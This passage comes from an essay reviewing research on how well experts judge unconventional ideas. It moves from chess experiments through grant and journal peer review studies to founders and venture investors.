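The players were unaware of this. Bilalic and McLeod (2014) recall one who refused to believe that the short mate had been there all along, saying "I would have noticed such a simple solution." Experts also failed to predict the effect in their colleagues. Twelve who were shown both solutions guessed on average that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the short one, but none did.

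But all six Grand Masters found the short mate, and across the whole group each extra 100 rating points multiplied the odds of finding it by about 3.7. If expertise simply made people rigid, the Grand Masters should have done worst. Knowing less didn't help either, since several players weaker than Candidate Masters tried the original position and all of them missed the short mate. Someone who had never heard of the smothered mate wouldn't be distracted by it, but this would probably help little, because average club players couldn't find the short mate even when nothing distracted them.

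Six Grand Masters is a small sample, but Bilalić and colleagues found the same pattern in 36 other strong players, using four different positions and a more natural instruction to find the best move. International and Grand Masters found it 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. The top players often saw the best move at once. In three of the positions, when they didn't, they still found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters. In the fourth position, the familiar move led to a forced loss, yet a quarter of the top group failed to find the better move.

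These experiments are better evidence about producing ideas than about recognising them, because the players had to find the move themselves, whereas a reviewer is shown the idea. Kahneman and Klein note that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grand masters missed but could appreciate once someone led them through the position. Mathematicians reacted to the hat tile in much the same way.

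A third experiment by Bilalić and colleagues is closer to what a reviewer does. Twelve specialists in one chess opening saw a position where a well-known plan works, then a second where moving one piece had spoiled the plan. All twelve solved both. In the last position, the piece was still on the spoiling square, but other changes had made the plan good again. Most players thought of the plan and dismissed it. Only four, all Grand Masters, chose it, and they went back to it because they were dissatisfied with every alternative.

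A reviewer makes a mistake by rejecting a proposal because it shares a feature with one that failed, without checking whether that feature still matters. Anyone who cited the 1969 proof about single-layer networks to dismiss neural networks in the late 1980s made this mistake, because by then researchers could train networks with several layers.

Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, uses the term "cognitive entrenchment" for a high level of stability in a person's mental models of a field. He proposes, on theoretical grounds, that entrenchment depends on the person's surroundings and focus of attention as well as on expertise, so experts can avoid it. Acar and van den Ende's finding that hard-working insiders did best when they drew on many fields would fit this, though the finding is shaky. The chess experiments suggest that players can also avoid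 entrenchment by becoming even more skilled.

### When expert intuition becomes reliable

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they worked together, but they agreed that intuition becomes reliable if the environment is regular enough to contain dependable cues and if people get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Confidence is a poor sign that either condition holds. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident. Klein's early research was on fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and then acted on it, with good results.

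Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had reached a similar view by comparing occupations. He found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and court judges. He argued that psychologists had disagreed about experts partly because those who admired them studied stable subjects such as physics, while those who doubted them studied the prediction of human behaviour. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that the conditions also depend on each other, because experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

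The task of judging unconventional ideas meets these conditions poorly. The environment has some regularity, since a biased comparison group or a violation of the conservation of energy is a bad sign whenever it appears. But the cues that mark an idea as unconventional don't indicate whether it is good. Wegener and Velikovsky both came from outside the field they challenged, annoyed its leaders and couldn't explain convincingly how their theories would work.

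Reviewers also get little practice at judging unconventional ideas. Suppose a reviewer with the strict judge's hit rate of 40% and false alarm rate of 1% reads 50 unconventional proposals a year for 30 years, and 1% of them are good. She will see 15 good ideas among 1,500 and endorse six of them, along with about 15 bad ones. If it takes ten years to find out whether an idea is good, she will learn the outcome of about 14 endorsements before she retires, four of them good, which is as much feedback as a chess player can get in a weekend.

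The feedback is misleading as well as slow, because she will probably never hear again of the nine good ideas she turned down. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" from the psychologist Robin Hogarth for settings where experience teaches the wrong lesson. His example is an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands in between. A panel that withholds money can similarly make its own predictions come true.

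None of this makes outsiders better judges. They face the same delays and have seen even fewer cases.

Experts can learn some parts of the task. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when a professional is skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A chemist reviewing a proposal has probably seen hundreds of faulty measurements and found out fairly quickly that they were faulty, but has seen few ideas transform chemistry. The chemist's judgement that an experiment has no proper control therefore deserves more trust than the judgement that the result would not matter. The danger is that the chemist gives both judgements in the same report and feels equally sure of each.

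Experts can also be good at noticing when a problem is beyond their knowledge. Some doctors realise that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Klein thinks this ability is a mark of real expertise. Kahneman worries more about professionals who are justifiably confident at one task and carry that confidence over to another. Both can be right, and reviewers of strange proposals probably include many experts who recognise their limits and many who don't.

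### Why knowledge doesn't always improve prediction

Experts often predict poorly despite their knowledge. Camerer and Johnson (1991), in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, reviewed research on jobs in which people predict a complicated outcome from a set of facts, such as whether a convict will reoffend. Simple statistical formulas were often more accurate than the experts. As Hambrick (1998) summarises the chapter, training improved predictions in some of these jobs but further experience did not. At some types of clinical assessment, professionals did no better than graduate students, though both beat novices. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at finding lung lesions.

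If judging ideas works the same way, a panel would judge almost as well if recent doctoral graduates replaced some of its senior members, but less well if the replacements had never studied the subject. The comparison is loose, since a lesion is easier to define than a good idea.

Camerer and Johnson attribute much of the error in expert judgement to configural rules, in which the effect of one fact depends on another. For example, an admissions tutor might consider only applicants with a grade average above 3.0 and a test score above 1200. This rule would reject someone with 3.9 and 1190 but keep someone with 3.1 and 1210. A formula that added the weighted scores would normally rank the applicant with 3.9 higher.

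Rules that combine two facts about a case are easy to apply and make good stories. They are also easy to fit to the past, because six facts form 15 pairs, and some pair will seem to explain almost any result. A reviewer who remembers two disasters that each involved an outsider and an unexplained mechanism may turn them into a rule that would have excluded Wegener's theory of continental drift.

Experts are also inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He then built a statistical model of each clinician, estimating how much weight the clinician gave to each score. On new patients, the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It had no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the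 same weights every time.

A later review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, found that formulas predicted more accurately than people in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in eight. These results strongly support using formulas to approve loans, where a bank has thousands of similar cases and knows who repaid, but give much weaker support for using them to judge unconventional ideas. Klein insists that a formula needs a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome and conditions that don't change much, and an idea that most specialists reject rarely has any of these.

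### How the judge's job affects the judgement

Two people with the same knowledge can judge an idea differently because they have different jobs. In Berg's study of circus professionals, most managers had been performers themselves, but they judged other people's acts less accurately than current performers did. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the study covered 177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs, whose accuracy fell between that of the other two groups.

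According to Lee, Berg's explanation is that people who create things first search widely for unusual combinations (divergent thinking) and then test them against what they know. Managers receive finished ideas and go straight to the testing, so they rely on what has worked before. Berg's laboratory experiment supports this explanation because he assigned the roles at random. In the circus study alone, people with conventional tastes might have been more likely to become managers.

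Berg also found that the creators' advantage was smaller among those whose poor ideas had succeeded. Creators may learn the wrong lesson from an undeserved success, as the typhoid doctor did from his successes.

Berg goes further and suggests that as people learn more about their field, their forecasts of new ideas are likely to get worse or at best stay the same. His circus results don't really show this. The creators knew a lot about circuses and forecast better than the study's 150 laypeople, even though the laypeople had the unusual advantage of predicting the tastes of people like themselves. Laypeople wouldn't have that advantage when judging a theory about stomach ulcers.

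*Do you see what I see?* (2025), a study from Erasmus University Rotterdam, combines an experiment with 11 months of data from an international company's internal platform for ideas to try to separate the effects of expertise from those of being the decision-maker. Expertise made people more likely to recognise and select novel ideas, while being the decision-maker made them less likely to. Expertise also made less difference to the choices of decision-makers than to those of other people. A company that promotes its best expert to choose ideas may therefore lose part of the benefit of that person's knowledge.

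These findings don't show who judges better. People who select more novel ideas may only be applying a lower standard, and someone who has to answer for a failed project has good reason to apply a higher one. Berg's study is more informative because he compared the forecasts with audiences' responses.

People may also dislike novelty without admitting it. Jennifer Mueller, Shimul Melwani and Jack Goncalo tested this in experiments published in 2012. Participants said they liked creativity when asked directly. The researchers also timed how quickly participants paired words about creativity or practicality with pleasant or unpleasant words, and found a bias against creativity when participants felt uncertain. In one experiment, the researchers made some participants less tolerant of uncertainty, and those participants rated a new type of running shoe as less creative. The researchers concluded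 that the bias "interfered with participants' ability to recognize a creative idea", as quoted by the Association for Psychological Science.

If the effect is real, it should be strongest when an idea's value is hardest to predict, as is the case with nearly all unconventional ideas. Berg's managers behaved as people with such a bias would, but his study wasn't a replication because it didn't measure hidden attitudes or vary how uncertain people felt. Mueller and her colleagues didn't compare specialists with outsiders, so their result is not evidence that outsiders are free of the bias.

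## What happens when scientists review novel proposals

Grant committees judge thousands of new ideas a year with real money at stake, so they are a better test of expert judgement than chess problems or running shoes. Their rejections also tend to be final. Daryl Chubin and Edward Hackett reported in 1990 that between a third and a half of natural scientists whose proposals were turned down gave up that line of research, so many wrong rejections probably never come to light.

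### Close reviewers are harsher

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run inside a real competition at an American medical school. The school wanted new ideas for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. It received 150 single-author proposals, averaging about six pages. The best 12 won $2,500 each and became the basis for a second round with $1 million in grants.

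The evaluators were 142 of the school's researchers, who had published an average of about 100 papers each. Roughly a third had worked on the disease, a third had written papers with someone who had, and a third had no link to it. Each evaluator rated the likely impact of 15 randomly chosen proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, which gave 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

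Random assignment gets around the problem that nobody knows how good a proposal is. About 14 people scored each proposal, some close to its subject and some far from it, so any consistent difference between their scores must come from the evaluators. To measure intellectual distance, Boudreau and colleagues compared a proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's papers. They used the cosine formula also used to calculate pivot size, then ranked all the pairings from closest to most distant.

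Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The gap between the closest and most distant pairings of evaluator and proposal was 1.1 points, or about 0.9 after adjusting for how generously each evaluator scored. Researchers who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. These differences are large given an average score of 5.7.

The distant evaluators may simply have had lower standards. Boudreau and colleagues did not track which proposals worked, so the scores can't show who judged better. All the evaluators were accomplished medical researchers, and the outsiders were specialists from other fields of medicine, so the experiment did not test how well amateurs judge proposals.

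### Noise, self-interest or limited cognition

Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations for why reviewers gave harsher scores to proposals close to their own expertise. One is noise, meaning that each score is the proposal's true quality plus a random error. Reviewers who know less about a subject should then make bigger errors in both directions, so their scores should be more spread out but have the same average. In the experiment, distant reviewers instead gave higher scores on average, with about the same spread. They also didn't mark down what they didn't understand out of caution.

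A self-interested reviewer might promote work in her own field or try to hold back a rival. Boudreau and colleagues did not find that reviewers were especially harsh towards the very closest proposals, or towards close proposals novel enough to threaten their own work, as one would expect if rivalry made close reviewers harsh. Scores rose steadily with the distance between a proposal and the reviewer's expertise, and the effect did not differ detectably between senior and junior reviewers or between men and women.

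However, the test for novel rivals had a standard error of about one point, so it could have missed an effect as large as the one it was meant to explain. Anonymity would not have removed rivalry either, because a specialist can tell that a proposal competes with her own work without knowing who wrote it.

Boudreau and colleagues favour the third explanation, limited cognition. A proposal is written to show its merits, and its faults are harder to see, so someone who knows the subject well will notice more of the faults. This is plausible and fits the steady rise in scores with reviewers' distance from the topic. But the theory could have explained the opposite result almost as easily, if experts were assumed to notice more hidden merits instead. The experiment is stronger evidence against simple noise than for this account of what experts see.

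### Whether the closest expert ranks proposals better

Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals twice, once by the average of all the scores and once by only the score from each proposal's closest evaluator. A proposal's position differed by 32 places on average, compared with about 50 for two unrelated rankings. If close evaluators had marked every proposal down by the same amount, the two rankings would have matched.

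Much of that difference could be noise, since one person's score is less stable than an average of 14. To check, Boudreau and colleagues adjusted the closest experts' scores for how generously each person scored in general and for the remaining differences in distance. If noise explained the disagreement, removing some of it should have brought the two rankings closer together, but among the strongest proposals they moved further apart. They concluded that the experts' ranking was more meaningful than the less expert reviewers' average scores, particularly for distinguishing between very good proposals.

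Summaries of the experiment often leave out this finding and report only that experts are harsh. The finding is indirect evidence, because a ranking can differ from the crowd's for a consistent reason and still be wrong. But it counts against the idea that a funder can make up for a lack of expertise by adding more reviewers, because averaging scores will not reveal a flaw that none of the reviewers can see.

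One harsh expert can also influence a whole panel. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects, then saw other people's scores and could change their own. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. How close the other evaluators' expertise was to their own made no measurable difference. A close expert who spots a real flaw can save a panel from a mistake, but a mistaken objection from someone who knows little about the subject may hurt a proposal's chances just as much.

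### The penalty for novelty

Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty separately from its distance from the reviewer's own work. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 possible keyword pairs, and its novelty is the share of those pairs that had never appeared together in any of some 21 million earlier medical articles. A proposal can therefore be novel even to the specialist whose work is closest to it.

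Very novel proposals got lower scores than similar, less novel ones. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth; among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. In an earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's rank by about seven places out of 150. That would move a proposal from tenth place to seventeenth, too low to win one of the 12 prizes.

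This result is less secure than the one about distance, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for each proposal's topic, its author's record and details such as the number of references. They had this information for only 689 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at 14 scores each. After the adjustments, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Without them, the gap was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

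The penalty for novelty grew as Boudreau and colleagues added controls. They find this reassuring, since hidden differences in quality would normally make the penalty shrink. A sceptic could reply that the estimate depends so heavily on adjustments to about 50 proposals that the study should be repeated before anyone relies on the size of the penalty.

Reviewers might also be right to mark down very novel work. Boudreau and colleagues say they cannot rule out that such work is worse on average. They point out that if novel projects are riskier, reviewers should disagree more about them or give more extreme scores, and the scores showed no sign of this. But reviewers who can't tell which risky projects will succeed would give them all similar, fairly low scores, which could accurately reflect the projects' average quality. Shi and Evans found that surprising papers attract more citations,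 which is some evidence that novel work isn't worse on average, although reviewers had already filtered the papers in their study.

A funder looking for rare breakthroughs may prefer very novel work even if it is worse on average, much as venture capitalists back long shots. Each score in the experiment combined a project's chance of success with its importance, so a low score could mean either that the project would probably fail or that it would not matter much if it succeeded.

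An unconventional proposal may benefit because few reviewers know its subject well enough to find its faults, but it may also suffer because it departs from what they know. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that experts close to a proposal's subject penalised novelty more than other reviewers did. This weakens the common claim that specialists reject new ideas that people from neighbouring fields would be more open to.

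### Feasibility and novelty in a NASA contest

A study of engineers judging designs for a space robot gives a clearer idea of what experts object to. For *When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation?*, Lane, Szajnfarber and colleagues (2023) recruited 374 people through Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for contract work. They judged 101 designs from nine NASA contests to design a robotic arm, or parts of one, for Astrobee, a robot that flies inside the space station. Each judge rated ten randomly assigned designs for novelty, feasibility and overall quality on a scale from 1 to 7.

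Some judges had expertise in robotics, defined as a score of at least 13 out of 17 on a technical test and two years' experience. Others had worked in aerospace, and some had both backgrounds. The rest had neither, but few of them were amateurs, since 87% of all the judges had worked in a technical organisation.

Specialists in either field rated the same designs about 0.4 points less feasible than outsiders did. Close reviewers at the medical school were also harsher. Specialists also gave feasibility more weight when judging overall quality. The table shows how much a design's quality score rose with each extra point a judge gave it for feasibility or novelty.

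| Judges | Per point of feasibility | Per point of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Without robotics expertise | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| With robotics expertise | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Without aerospace experience | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| With aerospace experience | 0.71 | 0.26 |

Suppose a robotics specialist and a judge without robotics expertise both give one design 6 for feasibility and 3 for novelty, and another design 4 for feasibility and 6 for novelty. By these weights, the non-specialist would rate the two designs about equally, while the specialist would rate the more feasible one more than half a point higher. The judges would disagree about quality even if they agreed on every fact about the designs.

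Judges with both kinds of expertise emphasized feasibility less than the sum of the separate effects would predict. Nearly half of what they wrote about feasibility concerned the design as a whole, whereas robotics specialists wrote more about particular parts. Lane and colleagues suggest that people who know both fields can see how an unfamiliar part might improve the complete machine. This distinction between experts is an important change from an earlier abstract of the study, *Are Experts Blinded by Feasibility?*, which attributed the preference for feasibility to domain experts in general.

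This finding is based on fairly few people. Only 13% of the judges, or about 50, had worked in aerospace, and fewer still also knew robotics. The shift away from feasibility was statistically significant, but the matching shift towards novelty was not. Lane and colleagues also didn't assign expertise at random, so people who have worked in two fields may differ from others in temperament as well as knowledge.

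The contest can't show whose weights were better, because Lane and colleagues compared the judges with each other, not with how well the designs worked. For equipment on a space station, where a failure is expensive and hard to repair, a strong preference for feasibility seems sensible. The same preference would serve a funder badly if the funder wanted early research that was likely to fail but cheap to try.

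### When reviewers know the applicant

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, reviewers seem to help applicants whose work is close to their own. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) found that NIH reviewers were both more biased and better informed about projects in their own area. Li described the method in an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), which used almost 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

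A close reviewer's expertise widens the gap in funding rates between good and poor applications, whereas favouritism raises both rates. Suppose that a committee with no close reviewers funds 25% of good applications and 15% of poor ones. If a close reviewer brought only expertise, the committee could tell good applications from poor ones more easily, and the figures might change to 30% and 10%. If the reviewer brought only favouritism, they might change to 30% and 20%.

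To see this pattern, Li needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists applying for large NIH grants have often done much of the work already, so they usually publish it even if they are turned down. Li matched applications to papers that the same people published soon afterwards, too early for the grant money to have affected them, and measured the applications' quality by citations to those papers.

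Better scientists get cited by more people, so Li also had to separate the effect of having a close reviewer from the effect of being a better scientist. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary ones, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. In the draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation. The link between quality and funding was also more than 50% stronger for applicants who had been cited by at least one permanent member.

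The benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. In the published abstract, the benefits only "weakly dominate" the harm. Still, replacing close specialists with more neutral judges would probably not improve the choice of projects.

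Committee members are unlikely to have cited an applicant from outside the field, so she gets no favouritism, and they are also less likely to notice if her proposal is good. However, Li's figures are averages over mostly established researchers and do not measure this disadvantage for newcomers. They are also weak evidence about untested ideas, which have no nearly finished papers to support them.

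### Why the bias runs in opposite directions

Reviewers whose own research was close to a proposal gave it lower scores at the medical school, but at the NIH such reviewers helped applicants win funding. Boudreau and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. NIH reviewers know who has applied, and they discuss applications in committee, where a supporter can speak up. The medical school's evaluators worked alone and did not see applicants' names.

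The two studies also define closeness differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted shared topics, whether or not the evaluator thought well of the author's work. Li looked at whether the reviewer had cited the author, which usually means the reviewer found the author's work useful. Two scientists who study the same hormone but belong to rival camps would be close by Boudreau's definition, but perhaps not by Li's.

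The stage of the research may matter too. An expert mainly sees possible problems in a six-page hypothesis, but can also see what has worked in an application full of preliminary results. So reviewers could be hard on undeveloped ideas near their own and generous to colleagues whose work they know. These two studies don't show which difference matters most. A funder could find out by giving the same close reviewers the same proposals with and without the applicants' names.

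Either bias can distort a competition. If reviewers are harsher on work close to their own, a proposal sent to the three specialists nearest its topic will score worse than an equally good one sent to people in more distant fields. If reviewers are more generous to people they cite, well-connected applicants will do better. Removing applicants' names addresses only the second problem.

### Journals seem to like novelty

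Journal editors and reviewers appear more open to novelty than the medical school was. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined peer review at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that authors rarely cite together. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when the reviewers had been equally enthusiastic about them, which suggests that editors, who make the final decision, somewhat favored novelty.

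Accepting a finished paper is less risky than funding a proposal, because an editor can see whether the novel idea worked, while a grant committee has to pay for the work before anyone knows. Researchers also drop many novel projects that fail, so the ones that reach a journal may be better than average. If so, editors could accept novel papers more often than ordinary ones and still undervalue them somewhat.

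The measure of novelty also misses much of what makes an idea unconventional. A paper that joins genetics to computing can have an unusual reference list without contradicting anyone. Someone who claimed in 1983 that bacteria cause ulcers could cite ordinary medical journals while contradicting what most gastroenterologists believed. Teplitskiy and colleagues give good evidence against a general dislike of novelty at journals, but weaker evidence about ideas that specialists think are wrong.

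Reviewers' opinions of novelty also depend partly on how authors present it. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compared the introductions of 15,328 *Nature Communications* papers with the reviewers' comments on them, distinguishing new theories, methods and results. Authors and reviewers both paid most attention to new results, but reviewers considered a wider range of qualities.

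Among highly innovative papers, those with stronger promotional language received more favourable comments on their novelty. Among moderately innovative papers, those with stronger promotional language drew more disagreement between reviewers. Authors who describe a very new finding modestly may therefore receive less favourable comments, as may outsiders who don't know how the field usually presents its claims. But the journal had accepted every paper in the sample, and authors may promote their work more confidently when it is better, so the language may not have caused the favourable comments.

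Harsh reviews don't necessarily mean that reviewers are hostile to good work. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026), which also uses review files from *Nature Communications*, reports that published papers tend to have higher impact when their reviews were more demanding. This could be because demanding reviewers improve papers, or because the papers that survive them were better to begin with.

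### Whether scores predict results

Grants that NIH reviewers score better produce better results on average. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. In the abstract reproduced in *Does peer review choose the best science?*, they report that grants with scores one standard deviation worse produced 7% fewer papers, which together received 15% fewer citations. The number of high-impact papers was 19% lower, and the number of patents that followed from the work was 14% lower. The pattern held after they allowed for each scientist's earlier publications, grants and institution, so reviewers were not just rewarding reputation.

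Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They pointed out that Li and Agha had included grants with scores too poor to be funded today. NIH institutes now seldom fund applications outside the best 20%, and some fund only around the best 10%. Fang and colleagues therefore analyzed only the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%.

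Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair with one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. Grants with scores in the top 2% received significantly more citations, but from the third percentile to the twentieth, scores predicted citations poorly.

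The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues estimated that each step down the percentile scale went with about ten fewer citations, or about 180 fewer at the twentieth percentile than at the first. But a prediction based on the score was typically wrong by around 600 citations. A funder awarding thousands of grants would therefore gain something from choosing applications with better scores, while a committee deciding between two strong applications would learn almost nothing from their scores.

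Even this modest average advantage may overstate reviewers' skill. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the NIH became stricter about which scores it would fund. Recent grants therefore tended to have both better scores and more citations, for reasons unrelated to reviewers' judgement. On the other hand, citation counts understate reviewers' skill when they backed important discoveries that were slow to be cited. *Research Funding*, by members of the same group, uses these results to argue for a lottery among strong applications.

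Journals show a similar mixture of competence and error. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015), Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Manuscripts with worse reviews later received fewer citations, and those rejected without review received fewer than those rejected after review. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited of the 808 manuscripts that were eventually published.

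But these journals reject nearly everything. If they had accepted 6% of manuscripts by lottery, they would still have missed all 14 about 42% of the time. So the result suggests that the journals weren't especially good at finding the most cited papers, but it doesn't show that they were biased against them. Editors rejected 12 of the 14 without asking outside reviewers. Editors at general medical journals judge papers on many subjects, so most of these misses probably came from people working outside their own speciality, not from specialist referees.

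Accepted and rejected papers are difficult to compare. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* explains that authors may improve a rejected paper in response to comments, that rejected papers come out later, and that papers in prominent journals attract extra citations because of where they appear. The last effect makes editors look like better judges than they are. It also makes it harder to interpret the finding in *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* that accepted papers received more citations than rejected ones published elsewhere. But it makes the 14 papers that succeeded without appearing in a leading journal more impressive.

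A journal can do well by its own standards and still miss exceptional work. Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication*, judged that 78% of the papers accepted by a leading chemistry journal deserved acceptance, based on later citations. They stress that such a figure depends on how many submissions were good to begin with, as it did for the strict judge in the earlier example. It also doesn't show which rejected papers would have been the most important.

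Reviewers are therefore reasonably good at removing weak work but poor at ranking the rest. This is what we would expect if experts learn to spot faults more easily than they learn to predict importance. Poor ranking would matter less to a funder that could support the best fifth of its applications than to one that could support only the best twentieth, because the first would rely less on small differences between strong scores.

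None of these studies shows that outsiders would be better at ranking the strongest proposals. At the medical school, the closest experts seemed the most discerning about those proposals, and Li's committees chose slightly better when they included close specialists. A funder that replaced close specialists with more distant reviewers would probably see higher scores all round but be no better at finding exceptional ideas.

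## Whether industry knowledge helps founders and investors

Business is a good place to study whether knowing an industry helps people spot good ideas in it, because investors eventually get their money back or lose it, whereas grant panels rarely find out whether their decisions were good. The question needs separate answers for founders and investors, because founders mostly work on their own ideas and investors judge other people's.

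### Founders who know the trade

*Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used US administrative records of firms, workers and owners to show that the founders of the fastest-growing 1 in 1,000 new firms were 45.0 years old on average when they started. The result was similar in high-technology sectors and in the regions best known for start-ups. Silicon Valley, by contrast, favours newcomers in their twenties, and Khosla said in 2011 that people over 45 "basically die in terms of new ideas".

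In a 2018 article for Harvard Business Review, Azoulay and colleagues reported that founders with at least three years' experience in the same narrow industry as their startup had an 85% higher success rate than founders with no relevant experience.

That is a big relative difference but a small absolute one. If 1 in 1,000 inexperienced founders builds such a company, fewer than 2 in 1,000 experienced ones do. Experience helps an investor rank a large pool of strangers, but inexperience is a weak reason to reject a particular founder when the investor knows much else about them.

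The advantage may not come from knowledge alone. People who have spent years in an industry also have savings, contacts and possibly their first customers, and someone with a good job may leave it only for an unusually good idea. A company can also grow without a novel idea, as when a restaurant manager leaves to build a conventional chain of 40 restaurants. So these results count against the belief that young newcomers make the best founders, but they don't refute Khosla's narrower claim that experts in an industry seldom produce its largest innovations.

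Young founders can also be insiders. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) recounts that the investor David Cowan of Bessemer Venture Partners supposedly avoided even walking past the garage where two students, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were building yet another search engine, Google. Page and Brin were new to business, but they were doctoral students in computer science at Stanford, and web search was their research subject.

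### Airbnb and Theranos

Airbnb is a better example of success by outsiders. Two designers and a programmer, none from the hotel trade, started it in 2008 to let people rent out rooms in their homes. That year one of the founders, Brian Chesky, sought $150,000 from seven investors for a tenth of the company. Five said no and two didn't reply. Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures also declined in 2009, because he and his partners couldn't see air mattresses on living-room floors as "the next hotel room". By 2014, according to Kerr and colleagues, Airbnb listed 500,000 properties and was far larger than any hotel chain.

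The investors who turned Airbnb down were mostly technology investors, not hotel experts, so their rejections don't show specialists failing to recognise an outsider's idea. Even an early supporter, Paul Graham, has written that he thought the idea was crazy, and that Y Combinator funded the company in 2009 because he liked the founders. Sequoia Capital was the first big venture capital firm to invest. The partner responsible, Greg McAdoo, had already spent more than a year studying the holiday-rental business, according to the journalist Leigh Gallagher's history of Airbnb.

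Theranos failed with an outsider as founder and mostly outsiders as backers. Elizabeth Holmes left Stanford at 19 to start the company, which promised to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It raised more than $700 million, and its largest investors included Rupert Murdoch and the family that founded Walmart. Two former US secretaries of state sat on the board.

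Investors who knew medical devices mostly stayed away from Theranos. John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the company in 2015, describes an early meeting at MedVenture Associates, a firm that specialised in medical technology. The partners asked detailed technical questions that Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, couldn't answer, and she left. Google's venture arm declined to invest after one of its life-science investors went to a pharmacy and took the company's blood test.

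Theranos is still weak evidence that specialists generally judge better. A jury convicted Holmes in 2022 of defrauding investors, so her backers were deceived as well as ignorant, although a specialist would have known which data to ask for. Expertise didn't protect Channing Robertson, a professor of chemical engineering at Stanford, who supported Holmes from the start and joined her board. Specialist investors also turn down nearly every company they see, so they will have rejected most of the failures even if their judgment is poor.

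### Why investors can afford to be wrong

Venture capitalists lose money on most of their investments and can still do well. Kerr and colleagues looked at American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but they produced about half of the total gross return. Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and by 2005 its stake was worth over $4 billion, enough to cover that investment and 319 others of the same size that returned nothing.

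An investor can tolerate a higher false alarm rate when returns are this skewed. Suppose that 1 venture in 1,000 returns 320 times the stake and the others return nothing. Backing all of them equally would return 32 cents per dollar. But an investor who recognised 60% of the winners would break even with a false alarm rate of about 19%. If winners returned only five times the stake, the same investor would need a rate below about 0.24% to avoid losing money.

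In practice, venture firms have a false alarm rate far below 19%, because they don't have the money to back that many ventures. Lyonnet and Stern (2025) cite a survey in which the average firm considers 200 ventures and invests in four. Even if all four fail, the firm has backed only about 2% of the bad ventures it saw. Most of the ventures that firms choose still fail, because good ventures are rare and hard to identify.

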